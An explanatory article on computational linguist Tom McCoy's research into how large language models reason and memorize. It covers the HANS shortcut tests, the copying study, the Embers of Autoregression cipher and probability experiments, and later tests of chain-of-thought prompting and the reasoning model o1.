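# Tom McCoy's view of reasoning in large language models

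## Two camps on language models, and McCoy's first answers (2019–early 2023)

R. Thomas (Tom) McCoy is a computational linguist at Yale University. Much of his research is on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and what their successes and failures reveal about how they work. McCoy earned a bachelor's degree in linguistics at Yale and a doctorate in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins, where for his dissertation he looked for compositional structure in the vectors inside neural networks. After two years at Princeton, he returned to Yale as an assistant professor in 2024. He argues that people should judge LLMs by starting from what developers trained them to do, rather than by treating them as humans or as mere copiers of text.

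Developers make an LLM by training a network on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they usually train it further to follow instructions. Another name for next-word prediction is autoregression. Given "the cat sat on the", the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.2 to "mat" and almost nothing to "equality". A program picks one word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (In practice the units are often pieces of words.) Multiplying the probabilities gives the probability of a whole string:

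P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.05 at the start of a text, "cat" 0.01 after "the", and "sat" 0.1 after "the cat". The string "the cat sat" then has a probability of 0.00005. This number measures how likely the words are as a piece of text, not whether they are true, so a false sentence in common wording can easily have a higher probability than a true one in rare wording.

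A language model can answer correctly through memorization, which means recalling material from its training text, or through generalization, which means handling cases that the text did not contain. Any model's training text includes "2 + 2 = 4" many times. Two random eight-digit numbers have probably never appeared together in that text, so a model that consistently adds such pairs correctly needs some kind of procedure.

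Cognitive scientists describe this using three levels of analysis distinguished by the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. For example, a cash register solves the problem of addition. Its procedure may be to add digits column by column and carry the one, and its hardware may be gears or a chip. Two machines can solve the same problem by different procedures, and nobody could tell them apart from their output on easy cases. McCoy's early studies of language models mostly concern procedure, while his later "teleological approach" begins with the problem.

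### The quarrel after GPT-3

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design that modern LLMs use. In Quanta Magazine's oral history, based on interviews with 19 language researchers, McCoy recalled that his own team considered looking into transformers that summer but dismissed them as "just a flash in the pan". In June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, tried to show colleagues that GPT-3 had merely memorized its impressive answers. After repeatedly testing it with logic questions, he admitted that it was "much more than a party trick".

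The best-known argument that no such demonstration could settle the matter appeared the same year. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns only from the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. They imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that observes messages between humans and learns the patterns well enough to reproduce them fluently. It would still never understand what life on land is like, because it has only ever had access to the patterns. Since the argument rests on what the system learns from, a better test score does not count against it, which is one reason the two sides kept repeating the same arguments. Emily Bender told Quanta Magazine that she and Alexander Koller wrote the paper to end arguments on Twitter, but that the arguments continued.

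Bender then wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" with colleagues including Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher at Google at the time. Gebru had watched people at Google push for ever larger models and wanted to know what could go wrong. The title compares a language model to a parrot that repeats pieces of what it has heard, arranged by chance.

The opposing camp based its view on the results of the previous few years. Sam Bowman, then at New York University, was checking the results that researchers submitted to a public leaderboard when he noticed that more and more of the progress came from using old or simple ideas at a larger scale. He concluded that scale would make the systems much more capable. Others expected it to lead to general intelligence, a prospect that Microsoft researchers later raised about GPT-4 in their 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence".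 Researchers surveyed their field in the summer of 2022, and one of the statements they asked about was "Scaling solves practically any important problem". Liam Dugan, a doctoral student, read the survey a few months before ChatGPT came out and thought the scaling believers sounded like "nutcases".

McCoy remembers the mood of those years as "Are you pro- or anti-LLM?" Dugan said that a student who wanted to do lasting work more or less had to take a side. McCoy's papers from the period are hard to place in either camp, largely because they are about smaller questions that an experiment can answer.

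### Right answers by the wrong route

The first of these papers came out a year before GPT-3. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, a task in which a model is given two sentences and must classify whether the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis). For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model could reach the correct label, "entailment", either by working out who paid whom or by detecting that every content word of the hypothesis appears in the premise.

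McCoy and colleagues proposed that models learn three shortcuts of this kind. With the lexical overlap shortcut, a model accepts any hypothesis whose words all come from the premise. With the subsequence shortcut, it accepts any unbroken stretch of the premise, and with the constituent shortcut, any complete grammatical phrase within it. The researchers expected models to learn these shortcuts because training rewards correct answers, and the overlap shortcut usually produces them in MNLI, the standard training set for the task. They counted 2,158 MNLI examples that fit the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by learning a second shortcut about the word "not".

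The team built a test set called HANS to check whether a model had learned the real rules or only shortcuts. They wrote sentence templates, half for cases where a shortcut gives the right answer and half for cases where it fails, and generated 1,000 examples from each, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not succeed by using the fact that books do not read students. A model that applies the real rules should do well on both halves, while one that relies on a shortcut will predict "entailment" every time, which makes it nearly perfect on one half and nearly always wrong on the other.

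They tested four models. The strongest, a transformer called BERT that Google released in 2018, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. Its scores on HANS, where guessing would give 50%, were as follows:

| Shortcut | A pair on which it misleads | BERT where the shortcut works | BERT where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
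| Subsequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

The six scores average about 55%, which alone would look like guessing. Only the split shows that BERT was doing something systematic. BERT scored 0% on the simplest reversal, from "The doctor saw the lawyer" to "The lawyer saw the doctor". Online workers also found HANS hard, averaging 76%, but they scored about the same on both halves (75% and 77%), so the shortcuts do not explain their errors. Three linguists scored 97%.

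The evidence in the paper suggests that BERT could represent who did what to whom. Earlier work had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, a task that requires telling subject from object. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed BERT's errors mainly to its training examples, which did little to train it to use that information for inference. To test this, they added 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to the training data and retrained BERT. It then scored 100% in all six categories.

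This repair only partly carried over to other sentences. On a separate set of short sentences with comparatives, a construction absent from HANS, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on the misleading cases from 28% to 73%. On long ones, accuracy rose only from 26% to 33%. The researchers also tried leaving one kind of passive sentence at a time out of the extra training. When the only passives in the extra training were ones on which the shortcut works, BERT scored 0% on those where it misleads. When the only passives were misleading ones, BERT scored 0% on the others, probably because it had replaced the original shortcut with a new one, answering "not entailed" whenever the premise was passive.

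BERT is a small model by today's standards and these figures are out of date, but the lesson about testing has held up better. A high score on examples that resemble the training data does not show which procedure the model used, because several procedures may give the same answers on all of those examples. To find out, researchers have to work out where the candidate procedures would give different answers and test the model there. The retraining result is also a caution for the sceptics, since a very low score may reflect the training data more than what the network is able to learn.

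### How much of the text is new?

When a model writes freely, there is no answer key, and another concern is that it may be copying. A coherent paragraph says little about the model's ability if a person wrote it and the model reproduced it from the training text. In *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023, first circulated in 2021), McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues measured how often this happens. They tried to settle a disagreement between two views. The "stochastic parrots" view, as they described it, is that models memorize examples and recombine them in shallow ways. On the other side were readers who saw GPT-2's story about talking unicorns in the Andes and assumed that nobody could have written it before. They named their method RAVEN after the bird in Poe's poem, in which the listener cannot tell whether the bird is repeating a word or composing one.

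The team trained three networks of different designs on the same 103 million words of Wikipedia and also tested OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on 7.7 billion words of web pages. They had each model continue 1,000 opening passages for about 1,000 words each, then searched the training text and the preceding passage for every sequence of words in the output. A sequence that appeared in neither counted as novel. People reuse phrases too, so the researchers ran the same search on the human text that originally followed each opening.

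The models produced novel short word sequences less often than people did. In the Wikipedia material, 6% of two-word sequences in the human text were novel, compared with 2% to 3% in the models' text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 31% for the human text and 17% to 22% for the models. Most of the models' sequences of five or more words were novel, and beyond six words, their sequences were novel more often than those in the human text.

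In grammar too, the models built new sentences mostly from familiar pairings of words. Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, produced sentences whose overall structure matched no training sentence 83% of the time, compared with 82% for people. Just 7% of its individual grammatical links, such as a particular noun serving as the subject of a particular verb, were new, compared with 13% for people.

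The models also sometimes copied long passages. Fewer than 5% of ten-word sequences were duplicates, but in several cases everything GPT-2 wrote after an opening, more than 1,000 words, appeared in its training text. Repetition in that text seems to be the main cause. The copied 100-word passages appeared there more than ten times on average, while a random passage of that length typically appears once. Some of the copied passages came from Wikipedia's 159 near-identical articles on the Boat Race, the annual rowing contest between Oxford and Cambridge. When asked whether models copy or generalize, McCoy summarized the answer as "Some of both!"

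These proportions depend on the researchers' decision to let the models choose only among the 40 most likely words at each step, which was common practice. When they allowed any word, the models' text became more novel than human text at every length, but its quality fell. Because random nonsense is also highly novel, McCoy and colleagues checked by hand whether the new words that GPT-2 coined were any good. They found that 96% were well formed, compared with 99% in human text, and 72 of 74 new plurals had the right ending ("Brazilianisms", for instance). GPT-2 did less well on meaning. About 12% of its new words did not suit their context, or probably did not, compared with 0.3% in human text. It also described a 4 ml tank that holds 10.4 ml. McCoy and colleagues consider this weakness consistent with Bender and Koller's view that such models learn form without meaning.

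The study is therefore evidence against the parrot comparison as a description of how models build sentences, but it leaves the octopus argument largely unaffected. It also examined small models. Of the models whose training text the team could access, GPT-2 had the most, and the companies behind most later systems do not release theirs. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) later studied the same question in more modern models in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. McCoy told Quanta Magazine that people who study an AI system's abilities should choose systems with accessible training data. Because most of the field does not, he said, its members have become more "LLM-ologists" than scientists.

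### The blurry JPEG

RAVEN searches for exact matches, so if a model rewords a web page, RAVEN counts the result as new. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, an essay for *The New Yorker*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023) based his account of LLMs on the possibility of such rewording. He began with a photocopier that saved memory by storing similar-looking patches of a page only once. When it copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, it labelled all three 14.13. This is lossy compression, which saves space by permanently discarding information. Chiang argued that ChatGPT does the same to the text of the web. In his account, its fabrications are like the wrong room sizes, plausible enough that one needs the original to spot them. Because ChatGPT cannot quote exactly, it paraphrases, which makes it look like a student who has understood the material.

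McCoy replied in an online thread that February. He argued that generalization can require losing detail. The plurals from the copying study fit his argument. A perfect record of the training text would contain only the plurals that occur there. A system that loses this list but keeps the pattern "add -s or -es" can form plurals that nobody has written. Losing detail can also cause errors. GPT-2 wrote "the 752th year", as if it had kept the regular ending but lost the exception for numbers that end in two. Comparing the model to a blurry picture accounts for this error, but not for the new plurals.

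Chiang had seen part of this. He wrote that the best way to compress a million sums would be to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator, but he complained that GPT-3 had not done so. It nearly always added two-digit numbers correctly, but its accuracy fell to 10% on five-digit numbers, and it seemed not to carry the one. McCoy's point is that a model that has lost detail may still have learned something general. That doesn't answer Chiang's complaint, because the model may not have kept the right things for a given task. Chiang's arithmetic example is, however, limited to GPT-3, a model from 2020.

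Others came to a similar view of compression. In *Are JPEG and LM similar to each other?*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho observed that giving probability to things absent from the original is a defect in an image file but lies "at the heart of generalization". In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), including McCoy's Princeton adviser Thomas Griffiths, measured compression in language models. They found that training brings models close to the theoretical limit on how much they can discard while keeping what they need for prediction. A model's closeness to that limit helps predict its scores on a wide range of tests. In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin explained that information is worth keeping during next-word training if it helps to predict the text that follows.

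## Embers of Autoregression: predicting errors from training (2023–2024)

A month after McCoy's reply to Chiang, OpenAI released GPT-4 and presented it partly through its results on exams designed for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, around the 90th percentile of test takers, compared with around the 10th for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also took the SAT, the GRE and sommelier theory exams. Some of these comparisons were too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a re-analysis by Martinez, who pointed out that the 90th percentile came from comparing GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had already failed it in July. GPT-4 would have been at about the 68th percentile among July test takers and about the 62nd among first-time test takers.

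Microsoft researchers went further in "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", arguing that the range of things GPT-4 could do showed the beginnings of general intelligence. McCoy and four colleagues saw a problem with this kind of evidence that correcting a percentile would not fix. People chose these exams because they are informative about people. Anyone who passes the bar exam can surely count 29 letters, so examiners don't check. That inference may fail for an LLM, and a test built for humans will mostly reveal abilities the model shares with humans and miss weaknesses peculiar to it.

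*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed choosing tests by asking what training had shaped the model to do. The title is a reply to Microsoft's paper on GPT-4, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The "embers" are traces of next-word prediction that remain in a model's behaviour on tasks that seem unrelated to it. The Microsoft paper has a section on the limits of producing text one word at a time, but McCoy and colleagues complained that evaluators seldom used this knowledge when deciding what to test.

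### From the training problem to a prediction

McCoy and his colleagues call their method the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos*, a goal. Biologists often reason this way. Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird, buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, so it should have a good memory for places. In spatial memory experiments, it does better than the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried food. Biologists can predict flaws the same way. The human body plan descends from animals that walked on four legs, which helps explain why people, who walk on two, get back pain.

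To apply this to an LLM, the researchers first described the problem it has to solve. They used a scheme from the psychologist John Anderson, who characterized such problems by a system's goal, environment and computational limits. For an LLM these are next-word prediction, Internet text and the transformer network. The researchers then asked what sort of solution these pressures favour. Neural networks learn statistics, and one trained to predict the next word in Internet text learns the statistics of word sequences. They used this to predict how a model would behave on tasks where such statistics ought to be irrelevant, then tested the predictions, since an analysis of a system's goal can be wrong. In Marr's terms, they started from the problem and used it to guess at the procedure. They did not need to look inside the model, because they were analysing "the factory in which the box was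 produced".

The central prediction concerns tasks with exactly one right answer, such as decoding a cipher. It comes from Bayes' rule, which for a given input says:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right, the likelihood, measures how well the input fits a candidate answer. The second, the prior, is the probability of that answer as a piece of text, regardless of the question. A perfect decoder would assign a likelihood of zero to every wrong answer, and zero times any prior is still zero, so the prior could not affect the result. But a trained network's estimates are rarely perfect, so several wrong answers keep a likelihood above zero, and the prior helps determine which answer the network gives.

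An example with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a coded message ends in "owl", where a reader would expect "own". The model's reading of the code favours "owl" by 10 to 1, but the prior favours "own" by 100 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 10/1 × 1/100 = 1/10, so the wrong word comes out ahead by 10 to 1. If the model read the code more accurately and favoured "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the right word would come out ahead by 100 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim that the problem an LLM was trained on has this form, so its behaviour should look roughly as if it multiplied the odds, though they do not claim that it actually does.

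They predicted that three factors would affect accuracy:

- **Output probability** is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text. It matters through the prior.
- **Task frequency** is how often a task, or a particular variant of it, appears in the training text. A model that has seen few examples of a task will have poor estimates of the likelihood.
- **Input probability** is how likely the text of the question is. Unfamiliar input may also make the likelihood less reliable.

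McCoy and his colleagues expected input probability to have the weakest effect, because networks usually cope with new inputs that resemble old ones. They expected output probability to matter more, because a model is nearly always at least slightly uncertain about its answer, so the probability of an answer can affect whether the model gives it.

McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably be sensitive to output probability, and any system that learns statistically would probably be sensitive to task frequency, so the argument does not depend on next-word prediction in particular. The experiments can show that learning from text shaped the models' behavior, but not that a different training objective would have shaped it differently.

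### Ciphers, temperatures and lists

The 2023 preprint tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Newer systems have since replaced all five, so the scores below describe models of that period. Most of the tasks have a short rule that works equally well on every example, so someone who knows the rule has no reason to do better on some examples than on others.

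To vary output probability, the team took 100 sentences from the news service Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then shuffled the words of that version to get "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used GPT-2 to check that the three sets differed in probability.

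The clearest results came from shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" People often use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers and puzzle hints online. Shifts of 12 and 13 are equally hard to decode, but rot-13 appeared over 100 times as often in a large sample of web text.

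GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13, the three most common shifts in the web sample. It scored below 3% on every other shift, including a shift of 2. GPT-3.5 scored 21% on a shift of 13 and 0% on the rest. In the 2024 version, accuracy spiked at 13 for every model except Gemini 1.0, which failed at all the ciphers. If GPT-4 had been counting back through the alphabet, as a person would, a shift of 2 should have been about as easy as 1 or 3.

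Within rot-13, the answer mattered too. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a shuffled one. The table gives its scores on some of the other comparisons:

| What varied | Task | More probable case | Less probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Put a reversed list of words back in order | An ordinary sentence: 97% | Shuffled words: 53% |
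| Output probability | Count the letters in a list | 30 letters: 97% | 29 letters: 17% |
| Task frequency | Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |
| Task frequency | Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Task frequency | Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Input probability | Encode a sentence in rot-13 | An ordinary sentence: 21% | Shuffled words: 11% |
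| Input probability | Give a public figure's birthday | Often mentioned online: 99% | Rarely mentioned: 23% |

The formula (9/5)x + 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so worked examples are common on the web, while (7/5)x + 31 has no special use. To test whether the temperature formula was easier only because it gives more familiar numbers, the researchers ran another version in which both formulas had the same correct answers. GPT-4 scored 44% on the temperature formula and 0% on the other. Its accuracy on the temperature formula also rose when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, although the arithmetic was the same. GPT-4 may have learned a general procedure that it could use only in a familiar setting, or it may have memorized many pairs of temperatures. The team could not rule out either explanation without GPT-4's training text.

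Sorting provided another check. Alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often in web text as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting in reverse is not hard in itself.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, including McCoy, 2025) highlights the contrast between counting 29 letters and counting 30, which is part of a wider pattern. Longer lists were generally harder to count, as expected, but GPT-4's accuracy at counting words correlated more strongly with how common the correct number is in web text (0.84) than with how large it is (0.70). Several models did best on multiples of ten.

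As predicted, input probability had less effect. For GPT-4, it made no significant difference to reversing lists, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms. Birthdays were the exception, because nobody can work out a birthday from a name. A model that has not seen the date often enough has no other way to find it.

The kind of mistake is perhaps better evidence than the scores, since many theories predict that a model will sometimes fail but few predict what it will write instead. The team took ordinary sentences, changed one word to an unlikely one and encoded them in rot-13. Both GPT models wrote the expected word more often than the correct one. "Owl" in the toy case comes from this experiment, and GPT-4 did answer "own". It also changed a plan to collaborate with "otters" into one to collaborate with "others". When GPT-4 could hardly decode a cipher, its output seems to have depended entirely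 on the prior. When asked to decode a sentence about a doctor of humanities, encoded with a shift of 10, it produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

GPT-4 did better on shifts of 1 and 3 than on 13, although 13 is by far the most common in the web sample. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's training text may contain a different mix of documents from the web sample. Claude 3 did well even on some rare shifts, which suggests that it had learned a more general way to decode. Still, other researchers tested different tasks and found much the same effect of familiarity. In 2023 Wu and colleagues reported that models handled Python code better under the real rule, where counting starts at 0, than under an invented rule where it starts at 1.

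### Choosing better tests

McCoy and colleagues advise evaluators to include examples that take the same work but differ in probability, and not to conclude from success on common cases that a model has mastered a task. For example, a rot-13 test made by encoding a few hundred sentences from the news would include few improbable sentences, so a model could do well on the test and still fail on such sentences. McCoy's earlier test set, HANS, was based on a similar idea.

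Asking GPT-4 how hard a question was did not help predict its errors. When the team showed it fifteen of its wrong answers on counting, swapping words and decoding, it rated the difficulty of every question as 1 on a scale from 1 to 10.

McCoy and his coauthors also recommend treating LLMs as a distinct kind of system, even when the aim is to compare them with people. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model will look human simply by answering correctly, and a test designed around human mistakes may miss mistakes that people don't make. They argue that researchers should first work out the model's own strengths and weaknesses, and only then ask which of them people share.

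### Objections

McCoy and colleagues claim that some things are harder for LLMs than others, not that LLMs cannot do them, so they mostly used plain prompts. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its scores on decoding ciphers, but it still did worse on improbable cases than on probable ones. Even a perfect score on both versions of a task would not contradict their claim. The claim is modest, which makes it difficult to refute. A model that still made plenty of mistakes, but no more on improbable cases than on probable ones, would count against it.

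Probability affects people's reasoning too. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same logic problems to people and to several LLMs. If all students read, and some people who read also write essays, it does not follow that some students write essays. People often accept the argument anyway because the conclusion is believable. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors. The models had the same bias. They also tended to be more confident on problems that people answered faster. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists later studies that found the effect in other kinds of inference, and describes its mechanism as poorly understood.

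This is a difficulty for the idea that LLMs are a distinct kind of system, and McCoy and colleagues concede part of it. They did not test people on their tasks, and they expect that people decoding the "owl" sentence would often write "own" as well. But they doubt that people's performance would vary so much from one shift to another, because a person can apply the same rule to each. That seems plausible but is untested. Lampinen and colleagues did find some differences between models and people, for instance in the mistakes models made on a puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule.

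The content effects are a weaker objection to the teleological approach itself, because both of the possible causes that Lampinen and colleagues suggest would lie in training. Models may copy human errors from their training text, or they may favour believable conclusions because most of the text they have to predict is believable. Ku and colleagues, including McCoy, list content effects in their survey as a bias that LLMs and people share.

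Another possible explanation for the errors is that LLMs receive text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so a model has to learn how each token is spelled. The team tested GPT-4's spelling on 1,000 single-token words, and it spelled 99.9% of them correctly. In independent work on GPT-J, an open model, Kaushal and Mahowald found that the vectors representing its tokens contain information about which letters are in them (*Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J token embeddings*). McCoy and colleagues accept that spelling may still be harder for a model to use than if it saw each letter, which could lower its scores on ciphers in general. Tokens are a less convincing explanation for the gaps between common and rare cases, because GPT-4 was also much worse at putting a list of words in order when the answer was improbable, and that task requires no spelling.

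A model could also avoid most of these errors by writing a short program. The researchers noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks. They count this in their favour, since their approach leads them to expect Python, but not a next-word predictor, to be good at ciphers. This is a sound defence of the method, but someone deciding whether to trust a product may learn little about the model with its tools from the scores of the bare model.

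*Against LLM reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a more general worry about explaining LLMs by next-word prediction. It objects to calling them "just" autocomplete engines because the phrase suggests that they can only memorize, and it cites evidence that they can learn general algorithms. McCoy and colleagues do say that an LLM doing arithmetic is best seen as a next-word predictor put to another use, but they do not infer that it can only memorize. They consider it remarkable, given how LLMs are trained, that they can decode rot-13 at all.

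The objection that McCoy and colleagues left most open concerns later training, in which models learn to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. They set this stage aside, arguing that it is much shorter than next-word training and so probably matters less. Length alone is a weak argument, since a fairly small set of extra examples had repaired BERT's errors on HANS.

Some better evidence supports their view. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after its training on human preferences. Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in content effects between models with and without instruction training. The models in the *Embers* experiments had already been through this later stage of training and were still sensitive to probability. None of this shows what would happen if developers did much more of this later training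 and rewarded correct reasoning, as OpenAI did with its next line of models, beginning with o1.

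## Testing models built to reason (2024–2026)

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, developed from chain-of-thought prompting. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers found that LLMs answered simple logic and mathematics problems better when the prompt contained worked examples, or just the instruction to "think step by step". Since an LLM predicts each word from the text so far, it can write down a partial result and use it later.

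A reasoning model is an LLM trained further, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of thought without being told to. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever tends to produce rewarded answers, such as those that match a known solution. McCoy and his collaborators first tested GPT-4 by prompting it to write out its steps, then tested o1, a reasoning model.

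### What kind of reasoning is a chain of thought?

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, went back to shift ciphers because a shift's difficulty does not always match its frequency in training text. They took seven-letter strings, all two tokens long so that differences in tokenization would not matter, and sorted them into five groups by probability. The most probable group had words like "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable had nonsense like "xcbrouw". They encoded the strings with all 25 possible shifts and showed GPT-4 a worked example that decoded one letter per line.

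When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it decoded 32% of the strings on average, compared with none at most shifts when it answered directly. It scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task using sequences of numbers, so it could do the arithmetic. If writing out steps had led it to apply the rule mechanically, it should have decoded the letters almost perfectly too.

The researchers considered several processes that might produce such a score. One is noisy reasoning, in which the model follows the right procedure but sometimes makes a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it moves one place along the alphabet correctly 99% of the time. Decoding seven letters with a shift of 3 takes 21 moves, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.99²¹, or about 81%. A shift of 12 takes 84 moves, which cuts the chance to 43%. With a shift of 25, going forward one place gives the same letter as going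 back 25, so a model that takes the shorter route needs only seven moves and succeeds 93% of the time.

By this measure, a shift of 13 is the hardest because it is equally far in both directions. It is also the most common shift online, so a model that relied on memory should do best on it.

| Process | Predicted pattern | GPT-4 with written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rule-following | 100% at every shift | 32% on average |
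| Noisy reasoning | Accuracy falls as the number of moves rises | Fell from a shift of 1 to 12, then recovered at the highest shifts |
| Memorization | A peak at the most common shift | A peak at 13 |
| Reliance on probability | Better scores when the answer is a likely string | At a shift of 13, 70% for common words and 26% for nonsense |

In a statistical analysis, the number of moves, the frequency of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a significant effect, but the probability of the encoded text did not. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar patterns.

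GPT-4's wrong letters are further evidence that it was doing something like counting. For a shift of 20, it should have gone back 20 places in the alphabet or forward 6, but it sometimes went back 6. One would expect this error from a system that mixes up the two methods, and it is hard to explain as faulty recall.

The steps and the final answer often disagreed. Of the 70 common words that GPT-4 decoded correctly at a shift of 13, 55 came after steps that spelled something else. It might write S, T, A, Z and then answer "stay". The same tendency caused errors with nonsense strings. At a shift of 4, GPT-4's steps were right for 21 of 100 nonsense strings, but its final answer was wrong for 14 of those. Correct answers after wrong steps were more common at a shift of 13 than at 4, perhaps because GPT-4 could partly decode a shift of 13 from memory, without using its steps.

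Still, the written letters mattered. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no steps. But errors in the worked example made little difference, so the example seems to have served mainly to show the format.

Prabhakar and her coauthors concluded that GPT-4 relies on memorization but also shows "some hallmarks of true reasoning", mainly that its accuracy depends on how many operations a problem takes. Shifts of 14 and 24 are both uncommon, so memorization alone doesn't obviously explain why a model would do better on 24. The researchers called this a "middle-ground" position between the view that LLMs reason and the view that they only memorize. Their evidence is indirect, since they inferred from patterns of errors that the model was counting, and it comes from a single task. They chose that task because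 few others let them vary difficulty and frequency separately.

### Testing o1

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1 on some of the tasks from *Embers of Autoregression* within weeks of the model's release. They left out the tasks with the most examples because o1 was expensive to run.

The largest gains were on rare variants of common tasks. o1 got 99.9% right when forming acronyms from the second letters of words, a task on which GPT-4 had scored 3%. Its score with first letters was 100%. o1 did about equally well on the common and rare versions of all five tasks in this part of the study, which suggested that task frequency might no longer matter.

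When a model gets nearly everything right, a gap between two versions of a task is hard to see, so the team made two of the tasks harder. In the sorting task, they gave o1 lists in which every word began with "i", which forced it to compare later letters. It then did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher task, they used messages that decoded to less probable text. o1 had decoded shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answers were likely sentences, but it did better on 13 when they were less probable.

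The probability of the answer had a clearer effect. o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. It also did better on probable answers in the other three tasks that tested this, including Pig Latin and reversing a list.

OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought but reported how many tokens each contained, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more for the rare versions of ciphers and acronyms than for the common ones, even though it was almost equally accurate on both. In the other three comparisons of common and rare tasks, it used about the same number for both.

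McCoy and his coauthors suggested two ways probability could still affect o1. It could bias the text of the chain of thought as o1 writes it, as it had with GPT-4. If o1 also compares several lines of reasoning, it might favour one that leads to a more plausible-looking answer. They argued that the results fit the teleological approach, because OpenAI had trained o1 to reason and had probably also trained it extensively on next-word prediction. The fit is fairly loose, however, because they acknowledged before reporting their results that reasoning training might make o1 less prone to these errors. Their theory therefore predicted the direction of any remaining gap but not its size.

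o1 has long been superseded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists nine successive leading reasoning models from March 2025 to March 2026 alone. A search for repeats of the o1 tests on models from 2025 and 2026 found none.

*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of automatically written instructions, reports the closest cipher result. It used words from the most probable group in the 2024 cipher study. OpenAI's o3-mini, an early-2025 reasoning model, decoded 98.4% of them across all 25 shifts with an ordinary step-by-step prompt at its highest effort setting. That is about ten errors in 625 attempts, so task frequency can hardly have mattered much for these words. The test left out improbable answers, so it cannot show whether answer probability, which had the larger effect in o1, still matters.

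Reasoning has helped less with counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, gave 205 models strings of identical items and asked how many there were. In half the measurements, the model lost count at 50 items or fewer, and the best model reached 627. Across 77 models that they could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on brought no median gain, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan argue that a chain of thought helps when a model can tie a partial result to a recognizable place in the text, and a row of identical items has no such places.

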